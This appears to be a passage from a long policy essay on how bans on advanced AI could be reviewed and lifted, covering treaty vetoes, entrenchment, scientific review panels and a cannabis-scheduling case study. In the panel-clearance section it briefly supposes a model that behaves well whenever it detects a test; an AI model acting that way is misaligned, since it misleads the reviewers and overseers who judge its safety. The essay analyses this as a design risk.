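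Finke proposes letting a state withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. He chose this period because the fastest construction of a leading AI data center so far took about four months, so signatories could respond if an outside country started building one. About 28% of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Allison Nau studied had a notice period of four months or less. Finke would include no withdrawal clause if no outside country could develop advanced AI.

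Four months would be too short for the disarmament that MIRI wants from a departing state, since MIRI's drafts give members 120 days just to find their chips and move them to declared sites. The two proposals differ because Finke wants members to be able to stay ahead of a rival outside the agreement, while Scher and colleagues want to stop a departing member from becoming one.

The five-year term also changes who benefits from a deadlock. Under MIRI's revised draft, the ban stays in place if the United States and China disagree, whereas under Finke's agreement, a government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the term to end. Finke partly anticipates this by suggesting that the consent of some signatories could be enough to move to the next phase, but does not specify which signatories, or whether they could extend the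 agreement more than once.

### Counting the vetoes

Each additional veto holder makes a restriction harder to relax. If *n* veto holders each independently agree to relax it with probability *p*, the chance that all of them agree is *p*ⁿ. When *p* is 0.9, that chance is 81% for two veto holders, about 35% for ten, and about 6% for the 26 states with a veto over Antarctic mining. If the book's draft treaty had 190 members, and each was 99% likely to accept an amendment, the amendment would pass only 15% of the time.

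Governments do not decide independently, because they would read much the same evidence about AI and allies tend to vote together. If the ten always voted the same way, they would agree 90% of the time, so the chance that all ten agree is probably between 35% and 90%. Members can also offer a reluctant state something in return for its vote, though this gives every state a reason to appear reluctant.

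Vetoes also protect against the opposite mistake, lifting a ban too early. Suppose AI is still dangerous, and each government has a 30% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. Ten veto holders would all make that mistake about six times in a million, and two would both make it 9% of the time. A majority of the 15-member council in the book's draft, with every member voting, would make it 5% of the time. If development was safe, and each member was 90% likely to see it, the same council would lift the ban more than 99.9% of the time. On these invented figures, a majority vote of 15 states is less likely than two vetoes to produce either error.

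The result depends on the mistakes in 15 separate judgments cancelling out. If most of the elected members followed the United States or China, the advantage would shrink or vanish. Neither country is likely to let others outvote it on such a question anyway, and a treaty that they refuse to join would be worth little.

If an agreement expires by default, a unanimity rule makes its restrictions harder to keep. Finke's agreement would have 33 signatories, China and the 32 members of NATO. If all of them had to approve an extension, and each was independently 90% likely to agree, the chance of extending it would be about 3%. Negotiators could instead let two thirds or three quarters of the members decide, so that a few holdouts could not force a restriction to lapse or to continue.

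### Whether to bind later governments

Unanimity rules and long notice periods are deliberate forms of entrenchment. In *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defended entrenchment in domestic law. They argued, against the traditional doctrine, that legislatures should be free to bind their successors, whom they already constrain by borrowing money, signing long contracts or building dams. A promise is also worth more to those who rely on it if a successor cannot easily break it.

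That argument has some force for AI. If the next president could easily lift a ban, China would have little reason to give up its own projects in exchange for four years of American restraint. A binding commitment also makes sense because a few firms would be tempted by the quick gains from breaking the ban, while everyone would bear the risk.

The objection to entrenchment is that later voters deserve the same power to govern themselves, and may know better. John Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky answered Posner and Vermeule along these lines. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport took a position in between, arguing that a legislature may entrench a law against simple majorities if the law itself needed a supermajority to pass. Otherwise a party with 51% of the seats could require 67% to undo its work. An American treaty would meet their test, since the Senate must approve it by two thirds. But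 the objection that later voters may know better is especially strong for AI, because people writing a ban in 2026 would be binding their successors based on guesses about systems that do not exist yet.

Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs pointed out in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015) that a party can entrench its policies through formal rules, but can do so just as well by changing who votes or which interest groups are strong, for example with laws that help or weaken trade unions. They saw no good reason to condemn formal entrenchment while tolerating the other kinds. An AI treaty would bind its members partly through formal rules and partly by changing their circumstances. Even if the treaty were easy to amend, a country that had given up its chip factories and whose researchers had moved to other fields could not quickly resume competing in AI.

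American law protects treaties less than the two-thirds Senate vote needed to approve them suggests. Congress can override a treaty in domestic law by passing a later statute, although the country would then be in breach of the treaty. Presidents have also withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress, as George W. Bush did with the ABM Treaty. In December 2023 Congress barred any president from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, and it could set the same condition for an AI treaty. No court has decided whether Congress can bind a president in this way.

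Entrenchment can also be designed to weaken over time. An AI treaty might require unanimity to relax its limits in the first ten years and the consent of three quarters of the members after that. This would protect the limits most strongly while governments knew least about AI, and it would give developers a date to prepare for.

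## Designing independent scientific reviews

Whoever has the power to lift a restriction on AI has to find out whether the danger has passed. Most legislators and diplomats could not judge that themselves, so they would need a scientific review.

Designing a review involves six choices: what triggers it (usually a date), who sets the question, who appoints the reviewers, whether they can demand data, which side bears the burden of proof and so loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and what, if anything, follows from the finding. One bad choice can undermine the rest, since even an excellent panel achieves little if it has to answer the wrong question.

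Most of the working examples concern air pollution, the ozone layer and satellite navigation, where people could measure what they were arguing about. They help more with how to organise a review of an AI ban than with how the review should reach its conclusions.

### What starts a review

The Clean Air Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, requires the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review the national limits on common air pollutants every five years. By April 2026, reviews for five of the six pollutants were overdue, according to Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026). EPA had last finished a review for carbon monoxide in 2011, lead in 2016 and ozone in 2020. It had not yet published a plan for the ozone review due in 2025.

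In the past, environmental groups often sued to force overdue reviews. Nobody had sued over these five because, Jenner & Block explained, the groups expected to dislike the Trump administration's decisions. If only outsiders can enforce a deadline, it will be enforced only when one of them wants the review's result. Companies would probably sue over a late review of a ban on general AI, while supporters of the ban would be content to wait.

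Strict deadlines also have a drawback. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to decide most applications by set dates. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that approvals bunched in the weeks just before a deadline. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had about 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. They were also more likely to receive a severe warning label later.

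Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the FDA disputed the study and prepared a rebuttal. Difficult applications may also take longer to review, which would produce some of the same pattern even if officials didn't rush. But in 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. It is fairly safe to conclude that the deadlines changed when officials decided, and likely that they made some decisions worse.

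Reviewers of an AI ban might rush to recommend lifting or extending it before finishing their work if the ban would lapse without a finding. They could also miss the deadline without consequence if the ban would continue by default. One remedy is to require them to publish the findings they have on the due date, list what remains unfinished, and take at most one short extension.

### The question

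EPA's reviewers have a fairly narrow question. The law requires the agency to set health limits that protect the public while "allowing an adequate margin of safety", and the Supreme Court held in 2001 that the agency may not consider the cost of compliance when setting them. Deciding what is "adequate" still takes judgment, but the law defines the question reviewers have to answer.

The European Union's AI Act requires a yearly review that can hardly find a ban unnecessary. The Act prohibits particular practices, such as using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, but does not ban general AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must assess once a year whether to amend the list of prohibited practices and the list of high-risk uses, which are legal under strict conditions.

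*AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission missed the August 2025 deadline for its first assessment. The Commission published the assessment, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (European Commission, 2026), on 20 May 2026. Its method calls for changing the prohibitions only if a harmful practice is missing from the list and other EU laws leave a gap. Both conditions are reasons to add a ban, and the method has no test for removing one. The list of high-risk uses does have a removal test, which requires the Commission to show that a use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not reduce protection.

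The evidence leaned the same way. Slightly more than 10% of the 547 responses to a public consultation proposed new prohibitions, and the European Commission counted people who skipped the question as satisfied with the list. Officials also searched 3,791 incidents in a database drawn mostly from news reports. This search can reveal harms that the law fails to cover, but it cannot easily show that a ban is pointless, because there may be few incidents whether or not the ban is working.

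Independent scientific review matters less for the AI Act than it would for a ban on general AI. Lawmakers prohibited manipulation and social control because they thought them wrong, and new research is unlikely to change that judgment. A ban that rests on a technical danger needs reviewers who can report that the danger has gone.

Finke, who proposed the five-year agreement between China and NATO, considers two questions for an expert council. It could estimate the chance of a catastrophe, such as human extinction, over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. Or it could judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, much as mathematicians judge solutions to the Millennium Prize Problems. The first question is closer to what governments want to know, but an answer to the second is easier to check. However, solving the listed problems would not make AI safe if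 the list had left something out.

The wording of such tests also needs care, because correcting a mistake in a treaty could require every member's consent. As printed, Finke's first test would end the agreement if the danger were substantially *lower* with it in place, which is when it would be doing the most good. Finke presumably meant the reverse.

### The burden of proof

The American decision to stop degrading civilian GPS signals is a rare case of a scheduled review promptly ending a restriction. From March 1990 the government added errors to the public signal for security reasons. *GPS SA Event Talking Points*, a government briefing, put them at about 100 metres. Officials turned the errors off in September 1990 for the military operation that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and restored them in July 1991.

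In 1996 the U.S. government announced that it intended to stop deliberately degrading civilian GPS signals within a decade, leaving the armed forces time to prepare. From 2000 the president was to receive a yearly report and decide whether to continue the practice. In the first year of these reviews, Clinton (2000), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, announced that it would end at midnight, making civilian GPS readings up to ten times more accurate.

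The declared policy was to end the GPS errors, so anyone who wanted to keep them had to make a case every year. One person made the decision and did not need to win a vote. The armed forces had also shown that they could instead deny GPS signals to an enemy within a particular region.

If removing the deliberate errors from GPS signals had been a mistake, the US government could easily have turned them back on. It announced only in 2007 that it would buy a new generation of satellites without the feature, according to *Selective Availability*, a page on the government's GPS website. Lifting a ban on superintelligence might not be reversible, so there is a stronger case for requiring those who want to lift it to prove that doing so is safe. But if nobody can ever meet the standard of proof, the review is a formality. Critics made that complaint about the reviews that kept cannabis in the strictest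 American drug category for decades.

### Who appoints the reviewers

The Clean Air Act requires an independent committee of seven to review the air standards and recommend changes. The committee must include a member of the National Academy of Sciences, a physician and someone from a state pollution agency. The head of the EPA appoints all seven, even though the committee advises on that official's own standards.

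Administrations of both parties have dismissed EPA's scientific advisers. In 2018, while EPA was speeding up its reviews, it disbanded a separate panel of specialists on a single pollutant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020). In 2021 the agency's new head, Michael Regan, dismissed the committee appointed under President Trump. The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees* reported that two of the dismissed members were among the seven replacements.

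In January 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed the members again, a day before the Senate confirmed Lee Zeldin as head of EPA (The Hill's *EPA dismisses clean air, science advisory boards*). Reilly (2025), in *‘Do what y’all need to do’*, found that officials had written down almost no explanation, even internally. EPA named a new committee more than 13 months after the dismissals (*Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members*, 2026). Its members include employees of the steelmaker Nucor and the chemical manufacturer Orion Engineered Carbons, as well as two state regulators. Industry scientists may know a lot about pollution, but their employers have money at stake in the standards.

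Repeatedly replacing a committee's members can also make it less useful to the officials who control it. Courts have given the EPA committee's advice heavy weight when judging the agency's rules, and a lawyer at the firm Foley Hoag once called agreement with the committee both necessary and sufficient for a rule to survive a court challenge. In Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026), the same lawyer suggested that judges might now defer to the committee less.

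A panel on AI would need better protection, because a president who wanted a ban lifted could otherwise appoint seven people who agreed. Fixed, overlapping terms would help, as would a rule against dismissing members without cause. Several bodies could also share the appointments, so that no one official could choose a majority. These measures would not remove every conflict of interest, since many people who understand advanced AI have worked for the companies that build it or for groups that campaign against it.

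### Data, and what follows from a finding

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) links evidence to action more strongly. It requires governments to reassess their controls on ozone-destroying chemicals at least every four years. They convene panels of experts at least a year beforehand and jointly decide who sits on them, so no single government can replace the members. Each country must also report how much of these chemicals it produced, imported and exported within nine months of the end of each year.

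Once the panels have reported, governments can change the size and timing of the required cuts. If they can't reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting, as long as it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The change binds every member, normally six months after formal notice, and no national parliament has to ratify it. Controlling a new chemical is harder because it requires a treaty amendment, which binds only the countries that accept it.

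The original treaty would have halved the use of the main CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the late 1990s. As evidence of worse damage emerged, governments tightened the schedule to require developed countries to stop using newly made CFCs by 1996, except for essential uses. Members adopted such adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018.

Most of these changes made the rules stricter, so they are weak evidence that the procedure would work for lifting a ban. It could work, because nothing prevents a vote to loosen the controls, and the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* still allows small uses of some chemicals, such as aerosols for treating burns. The panels could also measure the ozone layer itself without having to rely on what chemical companies told them, an advantage that reviewers of AI would lack.

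Article 112 of the AI Act requires member states and national authorities to supply information on request for the Act's yearly assessment, but it gives reviewers no similar right against companies. A panel reviewing a ban on general AI would need that right, because AI companies would hold much of the relevant evidence, including test results and records of failures. The panel would also need secure facilities, because copying an advanced model for reviewers would create another place it could be stolen from.

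The first AI Act assessment identified one clear gap: AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. But the Commission can only report such a gap and propose a law. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to ban these systems on 7 May 2026. The Commission's report came out 13 days later.

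Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does mention the duty to keep the prohibitions under review. Bertuzzi also reported that the Commission told a member of the Parliament in March that existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes, so the Commission's analysis may have helped. The law increased the number of prohibitions from eight to ten and removed none, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission's next assessment was due in 2026, according to its report.

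| Review | What starts it | Who reviews | What follows from a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| US air quality limits | A five-year deadline, often missed | EPA, advised by seven people whom its head appoints | EPA revises the limits if it thinks that appropriate; others can sue |
| Montreal Protocol | A four-year deadline | Expert panels that member governments choose jointly | Governments can vote for changes that bind every member |
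| Civilian GPS errors | A yearly presidential decision from 2000 | Government departments | The president could end the practice alone, and did |
| EU AI Act prohibitions | A yearly deadline; the first report was nine months late | The Commission, which helps to enforce the Act | The Commission may propose a law |

Only the GPS review ended a restriction, and it had no independent panel. A law on AI could set up an independent panel and provide that, if the panel found that the danger had passed, the restriction would end six months later unless the legislature voted to keep it. Supporters would then have to win the vote, as they do under a sunset clause, but only after scientists had examined the evidence.

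### The experiments a ban prevents

A ban can stop researchers from doing the experiments that would show whether it is needed. If a ban on superintelligence works perfectly, there will be no catastrophe whether or not the technology is dangerous, so even ten years without one give reviewers no reason to change their minds about the danger.

Other restrictions left scientists more to study. They could keep measuring the ozone layer after governments limited CFCs, and air pollution researchers can compare the health of people in cleaner and dirtier cities. Swiss scientists could still run field trials of GM crops during the ban.

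Reviewers of an AI ban could study models below the legal limit and estimate how more capable ones would behave. This would give early warning of some problems but miss any that appeared only in more capable systems. Theoretical work doesn't require a dangerous model, and mathematical proofs that an AI system meets certain safety requirements would be strong evidence. The requirements would still have to cover everything that could go wrong in the real world.

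The most direct evidence would come from a research exemption that let a few closely guarded laboratories train models above the limit. This seems reasonable for general AI, at least in small steps, but an experiment with superintelligence could cause the catastrophe the ban was meant to prevent, so reviewers would probably have to decide without that evidence.

### How much a panel's clearance is worth

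Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that a forbidden kind of AI is dangerous, and that a panel studying it raises an alarm 90% of the time if it is dangerous and 30% of the time if it is not.

In a hypothetical 1,000 such reviews, the AI is dangerous in 200 and harmless in 800. The panel clears 20 of the dangerous cases and 560 of the harmless ones, so a clearance lowers the chance of danger from 20% to 3.4% (20 in 580). If a second, independent panel then examines the 580 cleared cases, it clears 2 of the 20 dangerous ones and 392 of the 560 harmless ones, which lowers the chance of danger to 0.5% (2 in 394).

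The calculation is shorter with odds, which are the chance of danger divided by the chance of safety. The odds start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Each clearance multiplies them by one seventh, which is the chance of clearing a dangerous system (0.1) divided by the chance of clearing a harmless one (0.7).

| Independent panels that all clear the AI | Chance that it is dangerous | Chance that harmless AI gets this far |
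|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 100% |
| One | 3.4% | 70% |
| Two | 0.5% | 49% |
| Three | 0.07% | 34% |

Each extra clearance required, like each extra veto in a treaty, makes it harder for harmless AI to be cleared. With two panels, harmless AI would fail to get both clearances about half the time. Reviewers who feared blame for missing a danger would raise more false alarms, so harmless AI would fail even more often.

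How many clearances are enough depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the chance of danger, with *b* again the cost of a needless year and *c* the cost of lifting a ban too early. Ignoring anything the extra year might teach, lifting the ban is better when *pc* < (1 − *p*)*b*, which is the same as

*p* < *b*/(*b* + *c*)

If lifting a needed ban is as bad as keeping an unneeded one for ten years, the ban should be lifted only when the chance of danger is below about 9%, and one clearance by an independent review is enough. If it is as bad as keeping an unneeded ban for 100 years, the threshold is about 1%, and lifting the ban takes two clearances. At 1,000 years, it takes three.

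All of this assumes that the panels make their mistakes independently. Panels that use the same company's test results and the same methods will tend to miss the same things. For example, both might wrongly clear a model because it behaved well whenever it detected a test. Suppose the second panel misses 60% of the dangers that the first missed, instead of 10%, and clears 90% of the harmless systems that the first cleared. The second clearance then lowers the chance of danger only from 3.4% to 2.3%. If the second panel always agreed with the first, its clearance would not lower the chance at all.

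A biased choice of members does similar damage. If an official who wanted the ban lifted chose a panel that caught real dangers only 30% of the time and raised false alarms 5% of the time, its clearance would lower the estimated chance of danger only from 20% to about 16%.

Two review panels are more independent if different bodies appoint them, each collects some of its own data, and neither sees the other's conclusions before reaching its own. One could test models directly while the other looks for errors in the theory behind the safety methods. Even then, nobody could confirm that a panel would catch, say, 90% of real dangers, because there would be no past verdicts on superintelligence to check.

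## Cannabis in Schedule I: a review process that did not relax the rule for decades

Congress put cannabis in the strictest category of American drug law in 1970, partly as a stopgap while scientists studied it. Officials reviewed that decision several times over the next half century, and every review they completed left cannabis where it was. In April 2026 the government moved part of the supply to a lower category, but by early December it had not decided about the rest.

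### Five schedules and an undefined test

The Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules according to their potential for abuse, whether they have a "currently accepted medical use", and how safe or addictive they are. Kreit (2026) sets out the criteria and penalties in *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act*.

| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use | Example | Longest sentence for trafficking, if no mandatory minimum applies |
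|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | No | Heroin | 20 years |
| II | High | Yes | Fentanyl | 20 years |
| III | Lower than I and II | Yes | Ketamine | 10 years |
| IV | Lower than III | Yes | Diazepam (Valium) | 5 years |
| V | Lower than IV | Yes | Some codeine cough syrups | 1 year |

Schedule I drugs have no legal market outside approved research, while doctors can prescribe approved medicines in the other four schedules.

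The Act gives the power to schedule drugs to the Attorney General, who has delegated it to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) since that agency's creation in 1973. Before starting to reschedule a drug, the DEA must ask the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for a scientific and medical evaluation. HHS's scientific findings bind the DEA, and if HHS recommends leaving a drug uncontrolled, the DEA cannot control it. The Act sets no date by which anyone must review a drug's schedule. Either agency can start the process, or an outsider can petition for it, but if nobody does, the drug stays in its current schedule.

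Congress did not define "currently accepted medical use", so the DEA supplied its own definition. The agency also decided that any drug worth controlling belongs in Schedule I if it has no accepted medical use, even if its potential for abuse is low. Cannabis could therefore stay in Schedule I with heroin even if nobody believed the two were equally dangerous. In 2015 the head of the DEA, Chuck Rosenberg, acknowledged that heroin was clearly more dangerous, but cannabis stayed in Schedule I.

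### Fifty years of refusals

In August 1970 a senior health official, Roger Egeberg, advised Congress to keep cannabis in Schedule I at least until the studies then under way were complete. The Act also set up a commission to examine the drug. Its chairman was Raymond Shafer, a Republican former governor of Pennsylvania, and President Nixon chose nine of its 13 members. In March 1972 the commission recommended ending criminal penalties for possessing small amounts for personal use, while keeping commercial sale illegal. Nixon rejected the recommendation, and the law did not require anyone to act on it.

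Two months later the National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML), a campaign group, petitioned the government to remove cannabis from Schedule I. Officials refused to consider the petition, arguing that drug treaties ruled out the change, until a federal court ordered them to. Hearings on medical use began only in 1986. In September 1988 Francis Young, the DEA's chief administrative law judge, recommended moving cannabis to Schedule II and called it one of the safest therapeutically active substances known. His recommendation was not binding, and the agency's head, John Lawn, rejected it in December 1989.

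In 1991 an appeals court sent the case back to the DEA because a Schedule I drug seemed unable to meet parts of the agency's definition of medical use. One part required use by a substantial number of doctors, who could not legally prescribe the drug. The DEA then adopted a new test with five requirements, all of which a drug had to meet: a known and reproducible chemistry, adequate safety studies, well-controlled trials proving that the drug works, acceptance by qualified experts, and widely available scientific evidence. The agency denied the petition again in 1992, and the court upheld the denial in 1994, 22 years after NORML filed the petition.

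The people who wanted a change bore the entire burden of proof, and part of it was impossible to meet. The chemistry of cannabis varies widely between strains. Kreit points out that the plant as a whole could therefore never meet the requirement of reproducible chemistry, whatever the trials showed.

The DEA denied further petitions in 2001, 2011 and 2016, after reviews of about five to nine years. In August 2016 it rejected two, one from the governors of Washington and Rhode Island and the other from a nurse practitioner in New Mexico. Each time the agency also found a high potential for abuse, largely because so many people used cannabis, which meant that wider violation of the ban strengthened the agency's case for keeping it.

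### Research that the classification hindered

The DEA wanted randomised trials like those drug companies run to get a medicine approved. Such trials are expensive for any drug, and Schedule I makes them harder to run. Researchers need a special DEA registration, government approval of the study, and tighter security than for drugs in lower schedules. They can also have trouble recruiting volunteers and persuading their universities' ethics boards. Mikos (2024) observed that advocates had not yet completed a trial of cannabis that met the agency's standard.

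Supply was another obstacle. From 1968 one farm, at the University of Mississippi, grew all the cannabis that American scientists could legally give to volunteers. Researchers complained that it was weaker than the cannabis patients bought from dispensaries. In 2007 another DEA judge, Mary Ellen Bittner, recommended letting Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts, grow a second supply, but the agency rejected that recommendation too. In 2016, when it denied the two petitions, the DEA announced it would accept more growers, but it did not approve any until 2021.

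Some research continued despite the classification. In 1985 the government approved a synthetic version of THC, the main intoxicating compound in cannabis, and in 2018 it approved Epidiolex, an epilepsy drug that a British company extracted from plants grown in Britain. The DEA put both under looser controls than the plant, and in 2020 it removed Epidiolex from the schedules. A company can patent and standardise such products, which gives it a reason to pay for trials. Nobody had the same incentive to test the plant itself, so good trials would probably have been scarce even in Schedule II, though less scarce than in Schedule I.

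### A new test and a stalled hearing

In October 2022 President Biden asked HHS and the Attorney General to review the schedule of cannabis. HHS recommended Schedule III in August 2023. It had applied the DEA's definitions in earlier reviews, but this time it replaced them with a test of whether licensed practitioners were widely using the drug under state programs and whether credible scientific evidence supported that use. HHS counted more than 30,000 practitioners authorized to recommend cannabis and about six million registered patients. To judge the potential for abuse, it looked mainly at how serious the harms were rather than how many people used the drug.

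In April 2024 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which settles legal disputes between agencies, concluded that the DEA's five-part test was too narrow and that HHS's test was enough to establish an accepted medical use. It also concluded that HHS's scientific findings stop binding the DEA once formal proceedings begin, although the DEA must still give them significant weight. This second conclusion is probably why The Regulatory Review's *Who Is Really in Charge of Drug Scheduling?* (2026) describes the dispute as resolved in the DEA's favour, even though the DEA lost on the test for medical use.

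Attorney General Merrick Garland proposed moving cannabis to Schedule III in May 2024. He signed the proposal himself, and it stated that the DEA had not yet reached a view. The DEA still ran the required hearing. According to Lawrence and Pozen's *Drug Scheduling as Institutional Design* (2026), the agency's judge cancelled the hearing a week before witnesses were due to testify in January 2025, amid complaints that the DEA had tried to bias the proceedings. An appeal over those complaints remained unresolved for more than a year, during which the judge retired and the agency did not name a replacement.

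President Trump ordered the Attorney General in December 2025 to finish the process as fast as the law allowed. In April 2026 the acting Attorney General, Todd Blanche, scrapped the stalled proceedings and called a new hearing. He also immediately moved cannabis products to Schedule III if they were approved by the Food and Drug Administration or covered by a state medical license. The Justice Department based this order on his power to carry out American obligations under a 1961 drug treaty, which in Blanche's view let him skip the scientific evaluation, the hearing and the legal criteria. Kreit thinks the order conflicts with a 1977 court decision, which held that treaties set only a minimum level of control and that the usual scientific review governs anything stricter.

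After more than 50 years of petitions and reviews, the first change to the schedule of the cannabis plant itself came from an order that bypassed the review process.

### The hearing and the lawsuits

The hearing on all other cannabis opened on 29 June 2026, with a deadline of 15 July. The DEA now argued for relaxing the rule, and it admitted only opponents of the change as outside participants. In its closing brief, it asked Judge Derek Julius to "expeditiously recommend" Schedule III. According to Hasse's *Marijuana Rescheduling* (2026), the DEA mentioned its own pharmacologist once in that brief, while the opponents cited her 25 times in theirs. Opponents also attacked HHS's new test for medical use, which was the most important issue. A DEA lawyer replied that they could not challenge the test in an agency hearing, according to Law360's *Marijuana Rescheduling Critics Assail Government's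 Standard*, so that challenge would have to wait for the courts.

On 29 September Julius paused the case to consider a new report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO had found gaps in the agencies' written policies on scheduling, including on who does what. Three opponents asked to reopen the hearing for testimony about the report. Julius refused in October, noting that he already had more than 2,500 pages of testimony, but he admitted the report as evidence and let the parties argue about its importance (NORML, *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026)). In their final briefs, the DEA argued that the gaps did not undermine the proposal, and the opponents argued that they had damaged the process beyond repair (Angell, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026)).

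The pause ended with that round of briefs in early November. As of 3 December, Julius had not announced a recommendation. Whatever he recommends, the head of the DEA will make the final decision, and the losing side will almost certainly sue.

Opponents are already challenging the April order in court. In September, a federal appeals court refused a request from a drug-testing trade association and a pharmaceutical company to suspend the order (Angell, 2026, *Federal Court Rejects Marijuana Opponents' Request To Block Trump's Rescheduling Move*). The refusal did not settle whether the order is legal, and opponents filed another brief against it in November.

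Cannabis companies have also sued over how the DEA is carrying out the order. In October the agency registered hundreds of medical marijuana businesses but attached new restrictions, which three companies challenged in November. Three Republican-led states supported the companies, arguing that the restrictions would harm patients and state programs. On 25 November the court temporarily blocked the DEA from enforcing them (Angell (2026), in *Federal Court Pauses DEA Medical Marijuana Rules*). Gilmore (2026), in *Court Pauses DEA's November 29 Deadline*, a lawyer's guide for Californian businesses, cautions that the decision protects companies that applied on time but does not affect orders requiring a business to defend its registration. An agency that is overruled on a restriction can still have much say over how far the restriction is relaxed.

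### The case for strict control

Bertha Madras of Harvard Medical School and Paul Larkin of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in *JAMA Psychiatry* that political pressure had overridden scientific rigour in the Biden administration's rescheduling proposal, according to DB Recovery Resources' *Harvard experts expose political motives behind cannabis rescheduling push*. The timing gives this some support, since HHS changed its test within a year of the president asking for a review, and the old test could not have produced the same result.

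HHS's count of patients also shows that medical cannabis is popular, not that it works. Around 1980 more than 20 American states had legalised laetrile, a supposed cancer drug made from apricot pits, and it then failed in a clinical study. HHS did ask for credible scientific evidence as well, which laetrile would have lacked. In 2017 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found substantial or conclusive evidence that cannabis or its compounds relieve chronic pain, nausea from chemotherapy, and muscle stiffness reported by patients with multiple sclerosis. But the findings on nausea and stiffness came from oral doses of particular compounds, so they provide little evidence about smoking a plant of uncertain strength.

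Cannabis has also become stronger. The average THC content of cannabis seized in the United States rose from about 4% in 1995 to about 15% in 2021. In a 2019 study of 11 sites in Europe and Brazil, Marta Di Forti and colleagues found that daily users of high-potency cannabis had nearly five times the odds of a psychotic disorder as people who had never used cannabis. Some of that difference may exist because people prone to psychosis are more likely to use cannabis. Estimates of the share of users who develop a cannabis use disorder range from about a fifth to a third.

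These are good reasons to regulate cannabis and warn heavy users, but weaker reasons to keep it in Schedule I, because Schedule II includes drugs that are far more likely to kill their users. The opponents' stronger argument is that a medicine should have to pass proper trials. By that standard, the government relaxed the rule too early, and the long delay before 2026 was not a failure.

### How far the DEA was to blame

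Many legal scholars blame the delay on the fact that the same agency enforced the rule and decided whether to keep it. Marks (2025), in *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers*, argues that Congress split the work to use each department's expertise, but that law enforcement officials gradually took over decisions meant for health experts. Pozen (2024) sees no reason for the DEA to make any scheduling decisions, since it has a "deep material and ideological investment" in treating drugs as a criminal problem. He mainly blames Congress and thinks the officials acted reasonably given their jobs. Pozen would take away the agency's scheduling power, as would Lawrence, who advised the DEA from 2022 to 2023.

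*DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* (Hasse, 2026) reports a GAO finding that seems to point the other way. The DEA's decision matched HHS's recommendation in all 84 cases that reached a final decision. The GAO made no finding about cannabis.

This record shows that the DEA did not habitually overrule health officials. It shows much less about whether those officials were independent, because before 2023 they applied the DEA's own definitions and so would usually reach the same conclusion. The count also leaves out unfinished cases, and serious disagreement is a likely reason for a case to stall, as the cannabis case did when HHS finally disagreed.

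The two judges' recommendations are better evidence against the DEA. Young and Bittner each heard the witnesses and recommended relaxing a restriction, and the agency's head rejected both recommendations. However, courts upheld the agency's final decision in both cases. They had to defer to any reasonable agency reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abolished that rule in 2024, so judges will now have to decide for themselves what "currently accepted medical use" means, and either side could win at the agency and then lose in court.

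### What finally moved the rule

State legalization of medical cannabis played a larger part than new medical findings, whose role was fairly small. States began to allow medical use in 1996, and 40 had done so by 2025. Since December 2014, Congress has also used a budget rider to bar the Justice Department from spending money to obstruct those state programs. Millions of patients could therefore use cannabis as medicine despite its federal classification as a drug with no medical use, and HHS later cited these patients as evidence of its medical use.

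Public support for legalising cannabis had also grown, from 12% in 1969 to 70% in 2023 in Gallup's polls. Rescheduling offered the growing cannabis industry a large tax cut, because businesses that sell Schedule I or II drugs in violation of federal law cannot deduct most of their expenses. But the DEA denied two petitions in 2016, even though a majority had supported legalisation since 2013. The rule changed only after two presidents from opposing parties had told their officials to act.

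### What carries over to AI

Like the Controlled Substances Act, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act sets no date for ending or reviewing its permanent ban. The 2025 statement on superintelligence shares the drug law's other weakness, because it doesn't define its condition of "broad scientific consensus." If Congress copied that phrase into a law without defining it, the agency enforcing the law would probably write the definition, as the DEA did with medical use. That definition could last for decades, even if scientists outside the agency disagreed with it.

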